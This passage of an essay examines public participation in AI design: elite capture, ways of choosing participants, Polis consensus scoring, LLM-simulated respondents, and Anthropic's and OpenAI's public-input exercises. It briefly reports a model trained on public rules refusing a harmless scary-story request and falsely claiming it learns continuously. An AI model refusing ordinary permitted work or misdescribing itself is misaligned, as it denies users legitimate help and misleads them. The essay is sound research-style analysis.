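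These essays describe particular projects in detail, so they are better evidence of how capture happens than of how often it does. A broader World Bank review by Mansuri and Rao found that participants in such programmes tend to be male, and to be richer, better educated, higher in status and better connected to politicians than non-participants. This may be partly because poor people lose more by giving up a day's work for a meeting. Spending also tends to follow the preferences of the elite.

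Getting more people to a meeting may not give them more influence over what is decided. In a randomised experiment in Kenya, an environmental organisation mobilised people to attend a local government planning meeting (Sheely 2015). Many more people came, but the government did not adopt more of the projects that citizens had asked for. Only the type of mismatch between requests and spending changed, which Sheely takes as a sign that elites can adapt to higher attendance. Similarly, the facilitators in the Sierra Leone trial pressed for women and young people to take part, without lasting effect.

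Elite capture does not always do much damage. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) examines government welfare programmes in Indonesia, partly through a field experiment that varied how much influence local elites had. A 2013 version of the paper estimates that formal leaders and their relatives made up at most 15% of the population and were at most about 8 percentage points more likely than others to receive benefits. In a village of 1,000 people, that means at most about 12 extra recipients. These elites were also only 9% richer than everyone else, so money that went to them still went to people who could use it. Ending capture would have raised the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1%.

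Design decisions are harder to share out than welfare payments. If twelve undeserving people receive payments, most of the budget is still left for others. But a chatbot has one set of rules, so if a few well-connected patients control the decision about the phone line, they decide for everyone.

### Who gets into the room

Táíwò, an American philosopher, describes a subtler kind of capture, which can happen even when everyone involved means well. A freelance journalist, Helen, once offered to hand him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. But the story concerned a poor neighbourhood of a kind where neither of them had grown up. Táíwò is the son of skilled immigrants and was already a professor, and Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, points out that the same advantages that separated him from the people in the story explained why he was on the phone with her.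 The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A few rooms, such as newsrooms and conference rooms, have a lot of influence over what happens to everyone else.
2. People mostly reach those rooms through earlier advantages, such as education, money or a favourable immigration law.
3. So a member of a marginalised group who is in the room probably differs from most of the group in ways that matter to the discussion.
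4. If everyone else defers to that person as the group's voice, the group's most advantaged members gain control over its agenda and resources.

Táíwò accepts that the person in the room may still know more than anyone else there, and that deferring to them is often better than what came before. He objects to treating deference as the solution, because it doesn't change how people are selected for the room. The rule in DeVito's dating app study, which gave priority to the needs of trans women, has the same limit. It helped the trans women who had joined the study, but the researchers could not use it to learn what those who had never heard of the study would have wanted.

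His alternative is to build new rooms, and his example is Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to the Flint River in April 2014. A month later, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environment department had fifty trained scientists, but it insisted that the water was safe and produced a doctored report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with scientists who had laboratories, gave their neighbours sample kits and proved the report fraudulent. The state eventually agreed to a $600 million settlement for affected families. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was African-American, like many of the residents, so sharing an identity with officials had not protected them.

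The Flint campaign hardly needed a spokesperson, because a water sample is equally good evidence whoever sends it. The clinic could partly copy this by letting any patient report a failed booking by phone, by post or at the desk. These reports would show where the chatbot fails but not whether the clinic should keep the receptionists, so somebody would still have to choose who takes part in that decision.

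### Choosing the participants

Suppose the clinic wants twelve patients for its evening meetings, and 3% of its patients cannot text. It could find them in several ways.

| Method | Who probably comes | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection: the clinic advertises and takes whoever applies | People with free time, strong views or a liking for technology | Patients who never see the advert have no chance to apply |
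| Nomination: a patients' association and a disability charity each name some people | Active members who are used to meetings | It misses patients who belong to no organisation, and nominees may avoid contradicting the group that sent them |
| Random selection: the clinic draws names from its register | A rough cross-section of those who accept | A small group will usually get no seat |

Self-selection skews a sample in ways that are hard to predict. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) compares respondents to an online survey about Hurricane Milton with Florida's adult population. Respondents were more likely than other adults in the state to report a disability (29.1% against 14.0%) and less likely to have high incomes (10.5% against 15.0%), so volunteers are not always well-off. The researchers had also asked a language model which groups such a survey would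 miss. It correctly named Hispanic people among the most under-represented, but it ranked Black people as the most under-represented of all, although their share of respondents was within one percentage point of their share of the population. The clinic would do better to compare its volunteers with its own records than to guess who is missing.

The advantage of nomination over the other methods is that an association can question and replace the person it sent, whereas a patient chosen at random is accountable to nobody. But this only helps patients whom the association listens to. Staff at the Chicago senior centre introduced researchers to residents, and some residents were afraid of the centre's management.

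Random selection gives everyone on the list the same chance of being chosen, but it represents small groups poorly. If 3% of patients cannot text, a panel of twelve random patients has about a 69% chance (0.97¹²) of including none of them. Even a panel of 100 would have a 5% chance of including none, and would typically include only about three, who might easily give way to the other 97.

The clinic can correct this by reserving seats, for instance by drawing four of the twelve names from patients with no mobile number on file. Mansuri and Rao report broadly positive results from India, where village councils reserve seats for women and disadvantaged groups. The quotas shifted politicians' incentives in favour of those groups, and women who had held a reserved seat were more likely to stand for an open one later. The best compromise for the clinic is probably a random draw with a few reserved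 seats, perhaps with one or two nominees who report back to an organisation.

Someone still has to decide which groups deserve reserved seats. In *Which Humans?*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments judge research proposals on community leadership as well as community engagement. This would give communities more say, but funders would then have to judge who really leads a community.

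### How thirty people disappear in a count

People who take part can also lose their say when organisers add up the answers. Suppose a health service asks 1,000 patients whether all its clinics should take bookings only by chatbot. Thirty of them cannot text, and all thirty oppose the rule. Of the other 970, 873 approve, so the rule passes with 87.3%. If the health service had not asked the thirty, approval would have been 90%, so their unanimous opposition lowered it by less than three points.

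Polis, an online consultation platform, offers a different way of counting. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own. Taiwan used it in its consultation on regulating Uber, and Anthropic used it to draft principles for a language model. The software sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and ranks statements by how well they do in every group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula, which researchers also call group-aware consensus:

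score = the product, over all groups, of (1 + number agreeing) / (2 + number voting)

Each fraction estimates how likely a random member of the group is to agree. For a group that has not voted, the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half and prevent division by zero. Because the fractions are multiplied, one very low value makes the whole score low.

The table applies the formula to the chatbot rule and to a compromise that keeps a staffed phone line. Of the 970, 728 approve of the compromise, as do 22 of the 30.

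| Statement | Groups | Overall approval | Fractions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | The 970 and the thirty | 87.3% | 874/972 × 1/32 | 0.03 |
| Chatbot and phone line | The 970 and the thirty | 75.0% | 729/972 × 23/32 | 0.54 |
| Chatbot only | Two groups of 500, each with fifteen of the thirty | 87.3% | 438/502 × 437/502 | 0.76 |

When the thirty form their own group, the compromise scores far higher than the more popular rule. But Polis groups people by how they vote, not by whether they can text. If the 1,000 patients disagree mainly about something else, such as evening opening hours, the thirty may be scattered across both groups. The chatbot rule then scores 0.76 with exactly the same votes and looks like a point of consensus.

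Small groups often have little chance of appearing in Polis results, because the software can report only two to five groups. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with complete voting records. Of the 114 with a reported number of groups, 85 had just two. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Polis builds each grouping on the previous one, so the groups it reports may not be the ones that best fit the final votes, and Gelauff could not reproduce them from the exported data.

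The organiser of a conversation also affects whether the thirty appear. Organisers decide who hears about the consultation, write the opening statements (typically 23) and can reject statements from participants, who are not notified. Suppose one of the thirty writes that the phone menu is useless for deaf callers. Most people don't know whether that is true, so they pass. Polis shows statements less often when the first few voters pass on them, although a bug disabled this rule from March 2025 to July 2026. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the typical participant responded to only 15% of the statements available, so many people might never see the complaint.

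The organiser can solve part of the problem by asking people whether they can text. Polis ignores such background statements when it forms groups, but the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that organisers could define groups by the answers to chosen statements instead of using an algorithm. The health service could then calculate a separate score for the thirty. Remesh, a similar platform, usually fixes the groups beforehand and scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which would give the chatbot rule a score of zero. Both approaches require someone to think of the right group in advance and people to admit that they belong to it, and some may have good reason not to admit it.

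In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) propose a method that does not rely on a fixed set of groups. They treat every statement as a dividing line between the people who approve it and the people who do not, measure how well a proposal does on both sides of each line, and average the results. This picks up divisions that a single grouping would miss, and in their experiments it handled missing votes much better than Polis's method. But because the score is an average, a small minority can still have almost no effect on it. If only one statement in a hundred separates the thirty from everyone else, that statement can change the score by at most 0.01.

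Scores that protect small groups can also give those groups too much power. The Computational Democracy Project designed its measure to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", and says that one small united group can keep a statement from scoring well. The formula doesn't account for whether that group has the most to lose or the most to protect. Thirty landlords who voted together could give a low score to a proposal to make them explain rejected applications, even if 970 tenants supported it. A low score is therefore a good reason for organisers to find out why a group objects, rather than drop the proposal automatically.

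### Stand-ins

Some projects avoid having to choose community members by asking other people to speak for them. Delgado and colleagues describe policymakers who summarised what affected people had said, teachers who played the part of children in designing a robot, and actors who role-played patients for a health counselling bot. One interviewee recruited colleagues with similar backgrounds to the intended users, while admitting that employees of a technology company are "strange in different ways".

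A stand-in with relevant experience can catch obvious mistakes with little effort. A receptionist who has answered the clinic's phone for ten years knows a lot about why people call. But she hears only from patients who get through, and she has her own interest in keeping the phone line. She can reasonably report what callers ask for, but the clinic should not count her view as the patients' own.

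Other projects use models of people's preferences to stand in for them, as the food charity in Pittsburgh did when it let participants' models vote on each donation. This saves people from voting a hundred times a day, but a model records what someone thought when they trained it. One of Delgado's interviewees, who worked on a system for allocating resources, compared modelling participants' values to "trying to hit a moving target". The interviewee found that many participants had very different priorities by the end of training than at the beginning, because the comparisons used in training had made them think about other people's needs.

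### Simulated participants

Large language models have made stand-ins for human participants much cheaper. A researcher can tell a model to answer as a 70-year-old widow who cannot text, and repeat this for a thousand invented people. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed sixteen proposals to replace human participants with models, thirteen of them papers or reports and three commercial products. Fourteen proposals mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting people from harm, for example by testing on a model what to say to someone who is suicidal. Ten of the sixteen were broadly in favour, and only one was mainly critical.

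Agnew and colleagues list several practical obstacles to simulating participants with language models. The models make things up, reflect attitudes from the time of their training, and have trouble reproducing the range of opinion within minorities. Agnew and colleagues concede that better models might overcome all of these obstacles, so their main argument rests instead on what representation and inclusion require. Representing people means acting in their interests and responding when their views change, and including them means giving them some power. A simulated patient cannot withdraw her data, complain to a newspaper or refuse to cooperate, and the developer who writes the prompt keeps all the control.

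Their third objection concerns understanding. They imagine an alien who appears in a laboratory at night and clicks on one of two website designs. The researcher cannot count this as a preference, because she has no idea what a click means to an alien. With a human volunteer, she can assume that a click means roughly what it would mean if she made it herself. This objection is weaker for a practical survey, where a prediction can be useful even if nobody understands how the model made it. The objection about power applies even if the prediction is perfect. A health service that knew exactly how the thirty would vote could still ignore them, and they would not know that the question had been asked.

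Predictions for minorities are still far from perfect. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) summarises recent audits, which found that simulated answers come close to survey averages but vary too little and make minority groups look more alike than they are. In a 2024 audit by Bisbee and colleagues, about a third of the estimated effects pointed in the wrong direction. If a third of the thirty were happy for a relative to text for them, a simulation could easily give the same answer for all thirty.

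Models also rely too heavily on labels. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark, based on two large surveys, in which models overestimated how well identity predicts people's attitudes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' argument that prompts naming a single trait produce only a few generic characters, and that models are especially unreliable for people who belong to several groups at once. Helen made a similar mistake with Táíwò when she assumed she could tell what he knew from his race.

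A researcher could allow for such errors if they were consistent, but according to *Population Fidelity* (2026), Boelaert and colleagues showed in 2025 that which groups a model favours varies arbitrarily with the model and the topic. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) adds that changing the order or labels of the answers can change a model's choice. For the clinic, the results for older people matter most. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people aged 65 or over were among the groups whose opinions models matched worst by default. Describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly, though the study did not try this for age groups.

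Many of these audits used models that are now a year or more old. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulations improve when researchers train the model further on survey data or base each simulated person on an interview with a real one. It also reports that models are better at describing the distribution of a group's opinions than at simulating its members one by one. The clinic could therefore use a model to list objections it had not thought of, or to find confusing questions in a questionnaire before sending it out.

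The improvements depend on records of what real people said, so they do little for small groups that nobody has surveyed. To simulate its thirty patients well, the health service would first have to interview people like them, and it could use those interviews to ask about the phone line directly.

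## Can the public shape a general-purpose AI model?

A health service can find and talk to its thirty patients who cannot text, but the company that built the general-purpose model inside the chatbot has no list of the people its model affects. Millions of people use the model every day, in many countries and for purposes the company never hears about, and it also affects people who never use it. Suresh and colleagues argue that no affected community can meaningfully shape a model that its developer intends for almost everyone. They call this limit on participation the participatory ceiling.

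One obstacle is that companies have little reason to share control of their models. Managers answer mainly to shareholders. Large technology firms have long maintained that they are not liable for what individuals do with their products, so they lose little when a community is harmed. Working with an advocacy group can also expose a company to criticism and regulators' attention. Even a willing company has to protect its intellectual property and turn many conflicting comments into engineering work.

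The other reason is that participatory methods depend on people's knowledge of their own surroundings, and a model for everyone has no local context. A high-school teacher can point out many risks of using an AI tutor in her own classroom. But if a developer asks her whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, she has to reason about situations she has never seen. Suresh and colleagues compare this with the unconstrained brainstorming that frustrated residents at the Chicago senior centre.

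The first reason depends on who owns the models and what the law requires, both of which could change. The second would apply to any developer because, as Suresh and colleagues point out, a university, a government or an open-source project would also have to build the model centrally and away from the places where people use it.

But the second ground does not rule out the public setting general rules. People don't need local knowledge to have a view on whether a chatbot should admit to being a machine, and citizens vote on equally abstract questions in constitutional referendums. The ceiling argument is stronger when applied to single communities. A group that makes up one in a thousand of the population can expect one seat in a representative sample of 1,000, and general rules are unlikely to cover the harm it worries about most.

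### How outsiders take part now

Suresh and colleagues searched developers' websites and research papers for attempts to involve outsiders in general-purpose models. They judged each kind of attempt by the four modes of participation, from consult to own.

| Channel | What people do | How much say they have |
|---|---|---|
| Rating outputs | Paid workers compare two answers and pick the better one | Consult |
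| Writing rules | Members of the public propose principles, discuss them or vote on them | Include in some respects, but consult in what they can change |
| Red teaming | Outside experts try to make the model misbehave and report how they did it | Include if they discuss their findings with the developers, but consult in what they can change |
| Work on one field or group | Health workers, artists or disabled people identify the risks and uses that matter to them | Mostly include, with a few projects approaching collaborate |

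Ratings have the most direct effect on a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses them to train a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters judge an existing model by criteria the developer has chosen, and most developers publish little about who the raters are.

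Red teamers are usually specialists. They may work with a model for weeks and discuss what they find with one another, which is more than a survey allows. The developer still decides whether to fix each problem they find, document it or leave it.

Projects focused on one field gave people slightly more influence. In one, health workers and people who had given birth drew up principles for using language models in maternity care. They could discuss which uses were acceptable and where the data should come from, but they had no power over the models' developers.

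Suresh and colleagues reviewed attempts published by early 2024 that they judged relevant. Their review therefore shows that developers had not shared much power by then, which is weaker evidence of an inherent limit than of developers' unwillingness to share it.

### Rules from a thousand Americans

The most thorough test of public rule-writing came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation. Anthropic already trained Claude with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. During training, a model compares pairs of draft answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace human ratings. Changing the list should therefore change how the finished model behaves.

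Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what happened when members of the public supplied the principles:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. It admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and also discussed it with friends or family.
2. On the Polis platform, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, starting with 21 that the researchers had written. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.
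3. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. They ranked these by group-aware consensus, Polis's score for agreement across opinion groups. They accepted statements from the top down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result was a list of 75 principles.
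6. They trained one model on the public list and another on Anthropic's list of 58 principles, and kept everything else the same.

About half the ideas in the public list and Anthropic's list overlapped. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity, showing all sides of a question and being accessible to disabled people. Only Anthropic's list included avoiding the appearance of medical expertise.

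Anthropic's list also had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, and the public list has none. The researchers' opening statements included one that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives and another that it should prioritise marginalised communities, but neither is in the final list. The voters were all Americans, so if Anthropic had adopted the public list in full, chatbot users in other countries would have lost an explicit protection without having had a vote.

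| Measure | Model with public rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias test (BBQ) | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine categories |

The knowledge and mathematics scores were practically the same, so the public's rules did not make the model less capable. The bias test measures how often a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information for an answer. The model with the public rules did this less often in every category, including age, race, religion and disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger improvement for disability may come from the principle on accessibility.

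Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent in helpfulness and harmlessness, but the harmlessness ratings slightly favoured the model trained on Anthropic's rules. It led by 22 points on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, which means people would prefer it about 53% of the time. The difference is only just statistically significant.

The bias result is encouraging, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from involving the public. The public list also had more principles and less repetition, and it mostly described good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's list mostly described behaviour to avoid. A list written by Anthropic's staff in the same style might have done as well.

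Another test compares a model's answers with American opinion polls. The model that followed Americans' rules gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans, whether liberal or conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality.

### What became of the disagreements

Only statements with a consensus score above 0.723 got into the constitution, and more than half fell short. The score is the product of the levels of support in each opinion group, and Polis had found two groups, so a statement supported by 85% of each would have scored 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and narrowly missed the cut-off.

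Some statements, such as that AI should have emotions or be an ordained minister, failed because few people liked them. Others failed because the groups disagreed. Participants voted on one statement that an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so both were left out of the constitution.

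Leaving out both statements was fairer than imposing one group's view on the other. But a chatbot that advises a landlord or a tenant must still handle conflicts between individual and common interests. If the constitution does not cover them, the chatbot's response depends on the rest of its training, which the company controls. Suresh and colleagues use this example to argue that developers still choose what counts as foundational. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving the more popular ones more weight in training.

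They found little polarisation and suggest that public input could transcend partisan divides. However, agreeing that a chatbot should be friendly, honest and kind is much easier than agreeing on what it should do when honesty is unkind. The constitution does not rank its principles, so the model has to weigh them.

Participants also never saw how a model would apply their rules. The public list includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model trained on that list refused when the researchers asked it for a very scary story about death. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the same model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to improve continuously, while the model with Anthropic's rules correctly explained that its knowledge came from its training. The people who supported these principles probably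 wanted neither result. Showing them a few sample answers before the final vote could have revealed both problems, and Huang and colleagues recommend using such examples in future exercises.

### OpenAI's thousand participants

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. Roughly a third of the participants lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

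Each participant reviewed between five and twenty invented requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. One was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each request, participants ranked four answers. A model had written three of them to represent different opinions about the ideal answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They also explained their rankings and rated lists of criteria for a good answer.

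OpenAI then had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement between people and a model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

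Judging particular answers reduces the problem of missing context. The high-school teacher would find it much easier to rank four replies to a pupil than to compare two abstract values. But the company chose the requests, so participants could not raise situations it had not thought of.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and checked whether the ranking model then agreed more with participants. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher could infer preferences that the automated method missed, such as wanting a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of many more people.

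The proposals then went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the outcome:

| What participants supported | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted a clarification that allows it, whatever the topic |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
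| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until it had done more research and product work |

OpenAI accepted a clearer version of an existing rule but rejected or postponed the two requests that would have changed what its models may do. Its reason for refusing tailored political content is serious, because a participant who ranks four replies to one request sees only a single campaign message and isn't prompted to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million different ones.

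OpenAI could have explained this risk to participants and asked them again, but it did not. It also did not show them its final changes, and it admits that it may have misinterpreted them. The participants therefore had no chance to object to the refusal or to confirm that OpenAI had made the change they wanted.

### What changed in the models people use

Huang and colleagues' model was an experiment, but Anthropic used one of its principles in a product. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) lists Constitutional AI among the methods used to train Claude 3. Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the models' constitution and credited the public exercise as its source. The other 74 principles from the exercise did not replace the company's own.

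In January 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten constitution and noted in it that the text would change over time (Fortune, 2026). Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Groves and colleagues found this to be the most common kind of outside involvement in companies, and it brings in expertise without giving the public a say.

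OpenAI has changed its rules more often in response to the public. In February 2025, before the larger exercise, it reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes since the first version in 2024 came from public feedback, including feedback forms and published criticism. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version, but the public has no part in approving it.

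Changing the Model Spec also does not by itself change a model. OpenAI writes the document to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, and acknowledges that training can lag behind it or accidentally teach something else. To find out whether public input had changed a model, someone would need to test it on the same requests before and after the rule changed, and rule out other causes.

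OpenAI's researchers have built a tool that could help with this. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses the criteria that participants in the 2025 study rated or wrote. The researchers removed unclear and irrelevant ones, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. For the question about basic income, participants wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides and no suggestion that poorer people are lazy. A model's answer scores higher the more of these criteria it meets.

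To check the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of the comparisons. They therefore predict the group's average preference fairly well but individual choices poorly.

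Hitzig and colleagues published the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. On a request about polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted the Islamic context. The short version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. An outsider would learn more from the full version about whom a model's answers disappoint.

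They used the scores to compare several GPT-5 models, which generally met at least two of the four criteria in the short version. They present the scores as a way to diagnose models and warn that training a model to maximise them could produce long answers that satisfy the criteria only superficially.

Public input has therefore changed the written rules for deployed models in small ways. None of these studies measured whether a deployed model behaved differently as a result. The companies chose the participants, the questions and which changes to make, which fits the first reason for the ceiling.

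### A middle layer for each field

Suresh and colleagues think developers should still improve participation in the general-purpose model, but they argue that this will never be enough. They propose adding participation at two more layers, and name all three after parts of a floor. The foundation is the general-purpose model. The subfloor is a set of shared data, tools, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. Nonprofits, local governments, advocacy groups or unions would own it. The surface is a particular product in a particular place, such as the clinic's chatbot.

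Their main example is software that transcribes a medical consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record. The software has to understand many accents and dialects without changing the medical facts. Patients and doctors need to be able to correct the note, and to refuse the software altogether.

The developer of a general speech model may know little about how patients describe pain in a particular dialect, or which mistakes would be dangerous in maternity care. A single clinic knows more but has too few recordings of each dialect to test the software properly, and clinics testing separately would repeat each other's work.

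In the proposal, organisations that represent patients would together use recordings of speech from their communities to train a shared speech model further and test it regularly. One based in a mostly Black community could collect recordings of African American English, with Black midwives helping to decide what to record and which errors to look for. One that represents Asian-American immigrants could record their accents and idioms, and ask for checks on how the software handles conversations about mental health. Such tests are needed because speech recognition error rates differ by race.

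Patients and staff at each hospital would look at the test results and decide whether they want the software. If they do, they could add checks for the hospital's patients and rules on opting out. Otherwise, the hospital would not use it. Suresh and colleagues insist that the surface layer must allow refusal.

The proposal addresses both reasons for the ceiling. Patients' organisations have reasons to share control that a company lacks, and their members would discuss consultations they have had. The middle layer might also put pressure on the developer. A single reporter could not afford to fight an AI company over copyright, but Suresh and colleagues imagine news publishers and journalists pooling their claims, perhaps through a union, and demanding that AI companies pay for their articles or remove them from the training data.

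The main weakness of Suresh and colleagues' proposal is that nobody had tried it. They based their cases on real organisations and uses, and discussed each with an expert in the field, but they describe the cases as hypothetical. They do not explain who would pay for recording, training and testing year after year, although problems with funding and maintenance have ended many smaller projects. Te Hiku Media shows that a community can own shared data and a speech model, but it started with a broadcaster's archive, public grants and 2,500 volunteers. It also serves one people with a common language, so it did not have to settle priorities among separate groups, as a dozen patients' groups would.

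Extra training has limits too, because the adapted model inherits flaws from the original model. When a flaw harms a patient, the developer, the patients' organisations and the hospital could each blame the others. Suresh and colleagues compare this to an app store, where the owner sets conditions for the apps but responsibility for harm is unclear. A patients' group that volunteered its time might be held responsible for a mistake in a company's model.

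A subfloor can also become too broad. One that tried to represent all English speakers would be nearly as remote from any community as the company is. If subfloors are narrower, more of them are needed, and each needs volunteers from groups whose time researchers already overuse.

### Can local instructions get around the ceiling?

Suresh and colleagues mostly discuss adapting a model by training it further, which takes data and engineers. A clinic can also adapt a model by writing instructions in plain language. Twelve patients and two receptionists could write: "If someone mentions chest pain or says their chest is tight, stop booking and connect them to a nurse." They could test the instruction that evening and reword it if it failed.

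OpenAI divides the rules for its models into hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. The hard rules mainly concern serious harm and breaking the law. Developers and users can change the defaults on tone, length and point of view. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) presents ChatGPT as something people can customize.

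This weakens the second ground considerably, because a developer does not have to guess every local need if people can state their needs where they use the model. It also makes the middle layer cheaper, because patients' organisations could share tested instructions and lists of difficult messages instead of training a speech or language model themselves. Those instructions and lists may be enough for the clinic's chatbot.

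Instructions cannot supply everything a model lacks, however. If a model was trained on almost no Dendi, a clinic cannot make it fluent by telling it to answer in Dendi. Speakers would still need to produce texts or recordings and persuade someone to train a model on them. Instructions may also stop working as intended when the company replaces the model, so somebody has to test them again after each update.

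Most people probably won't change the defaults, just as most groups in Lee's experiment left the algorithm's division unchanged. OpenAI cites the influence of defaults as a reason to consult the public about them. The company also decides which rules users cannot override. A group that wanted tailored political messages could not get them by writing an instruction, whatever the participants in the 2025 study preferred.

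The larger problem is that the people who write the instructions are often not the people the system affects. In OpenAI's scheme, a developer's instructions take priority over a user's when they conflict. At the clinic, the managers control the developer's instructions, and a patient can change only what they allow. A landlord who uses a model to screen tenants can tell it to treat gaps in employment as a bad sign. Customisation gives the landlord more control over the model, but the applicants cannot instruct it to ask about illness first, and may not know that the landlord is using a model.

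## What would give affected people binding power?

A landlord who uses a model to screen tenants does not have to ask them what it should look for, and can ignore their answers after asking. Maas and Moreno Inglés think most participation in AI has this weakness, because developers choose whom to invite, which suggestions to follow and when to stop listening. Wielinga and Buijsman object to this as domination, and Maas and Moreno Inglés compare it to life under a benevolent dictator.

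They conclude that participation needs "teeth", meaning legal and economic arrangements that developers cannot drop when it suits them. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute, because each company does best by letting its competitors bear the cost of keeping them.

Reformers have tried or proposed several such arrangements. They differ in who can use them and what they can stop.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it can stop |
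|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to assess or consult | Regulators, sometimes after a complaint | Use of a system whose operator has skipped the required steps |
| Union contract | Workers with enough bargaining power | Practices that the contract names |
| Participation Ledger | Community representatives whom an organisation has authorised | One function of a system, inside that organisation |
| Local ballot | Voters in one place | A building on local land |
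| Ownership | Members of the organisation that owns a system | Any use of that system or its data |
| Citizens' assembly | People invited to take part | Nothing, unless a government agrees to act on the result |

### Duties to assess and consult

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The law's list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications and deciding who gets public benefits. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private company that sorts job applications with AI does not have to do the assessment. Organisations that do one must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market (European Union,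 2024).

Article 27 does not require anyone to talk to the people affected, so a clinic could comply without speaking to any patients. The closest the Act comes is a recital saying that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, but recitals are explanatory and create no duties of their own.

The duty does not apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation also lets an organisation reuse parts of a data protection assessment it has already done, where those parts meet the requirement.

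*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and other campaign groups, welcomes the decision to keep the assessments, which industry had wanted to remove or replace. The groups accept that reusing a data protection assessment can avoid duplicated work, but they fear that organisations will treat it as enough. In practice such assessments concentrate on data security. An assessor looking for data breaches would miss a patient who cannot book an appointment because she cannot text.

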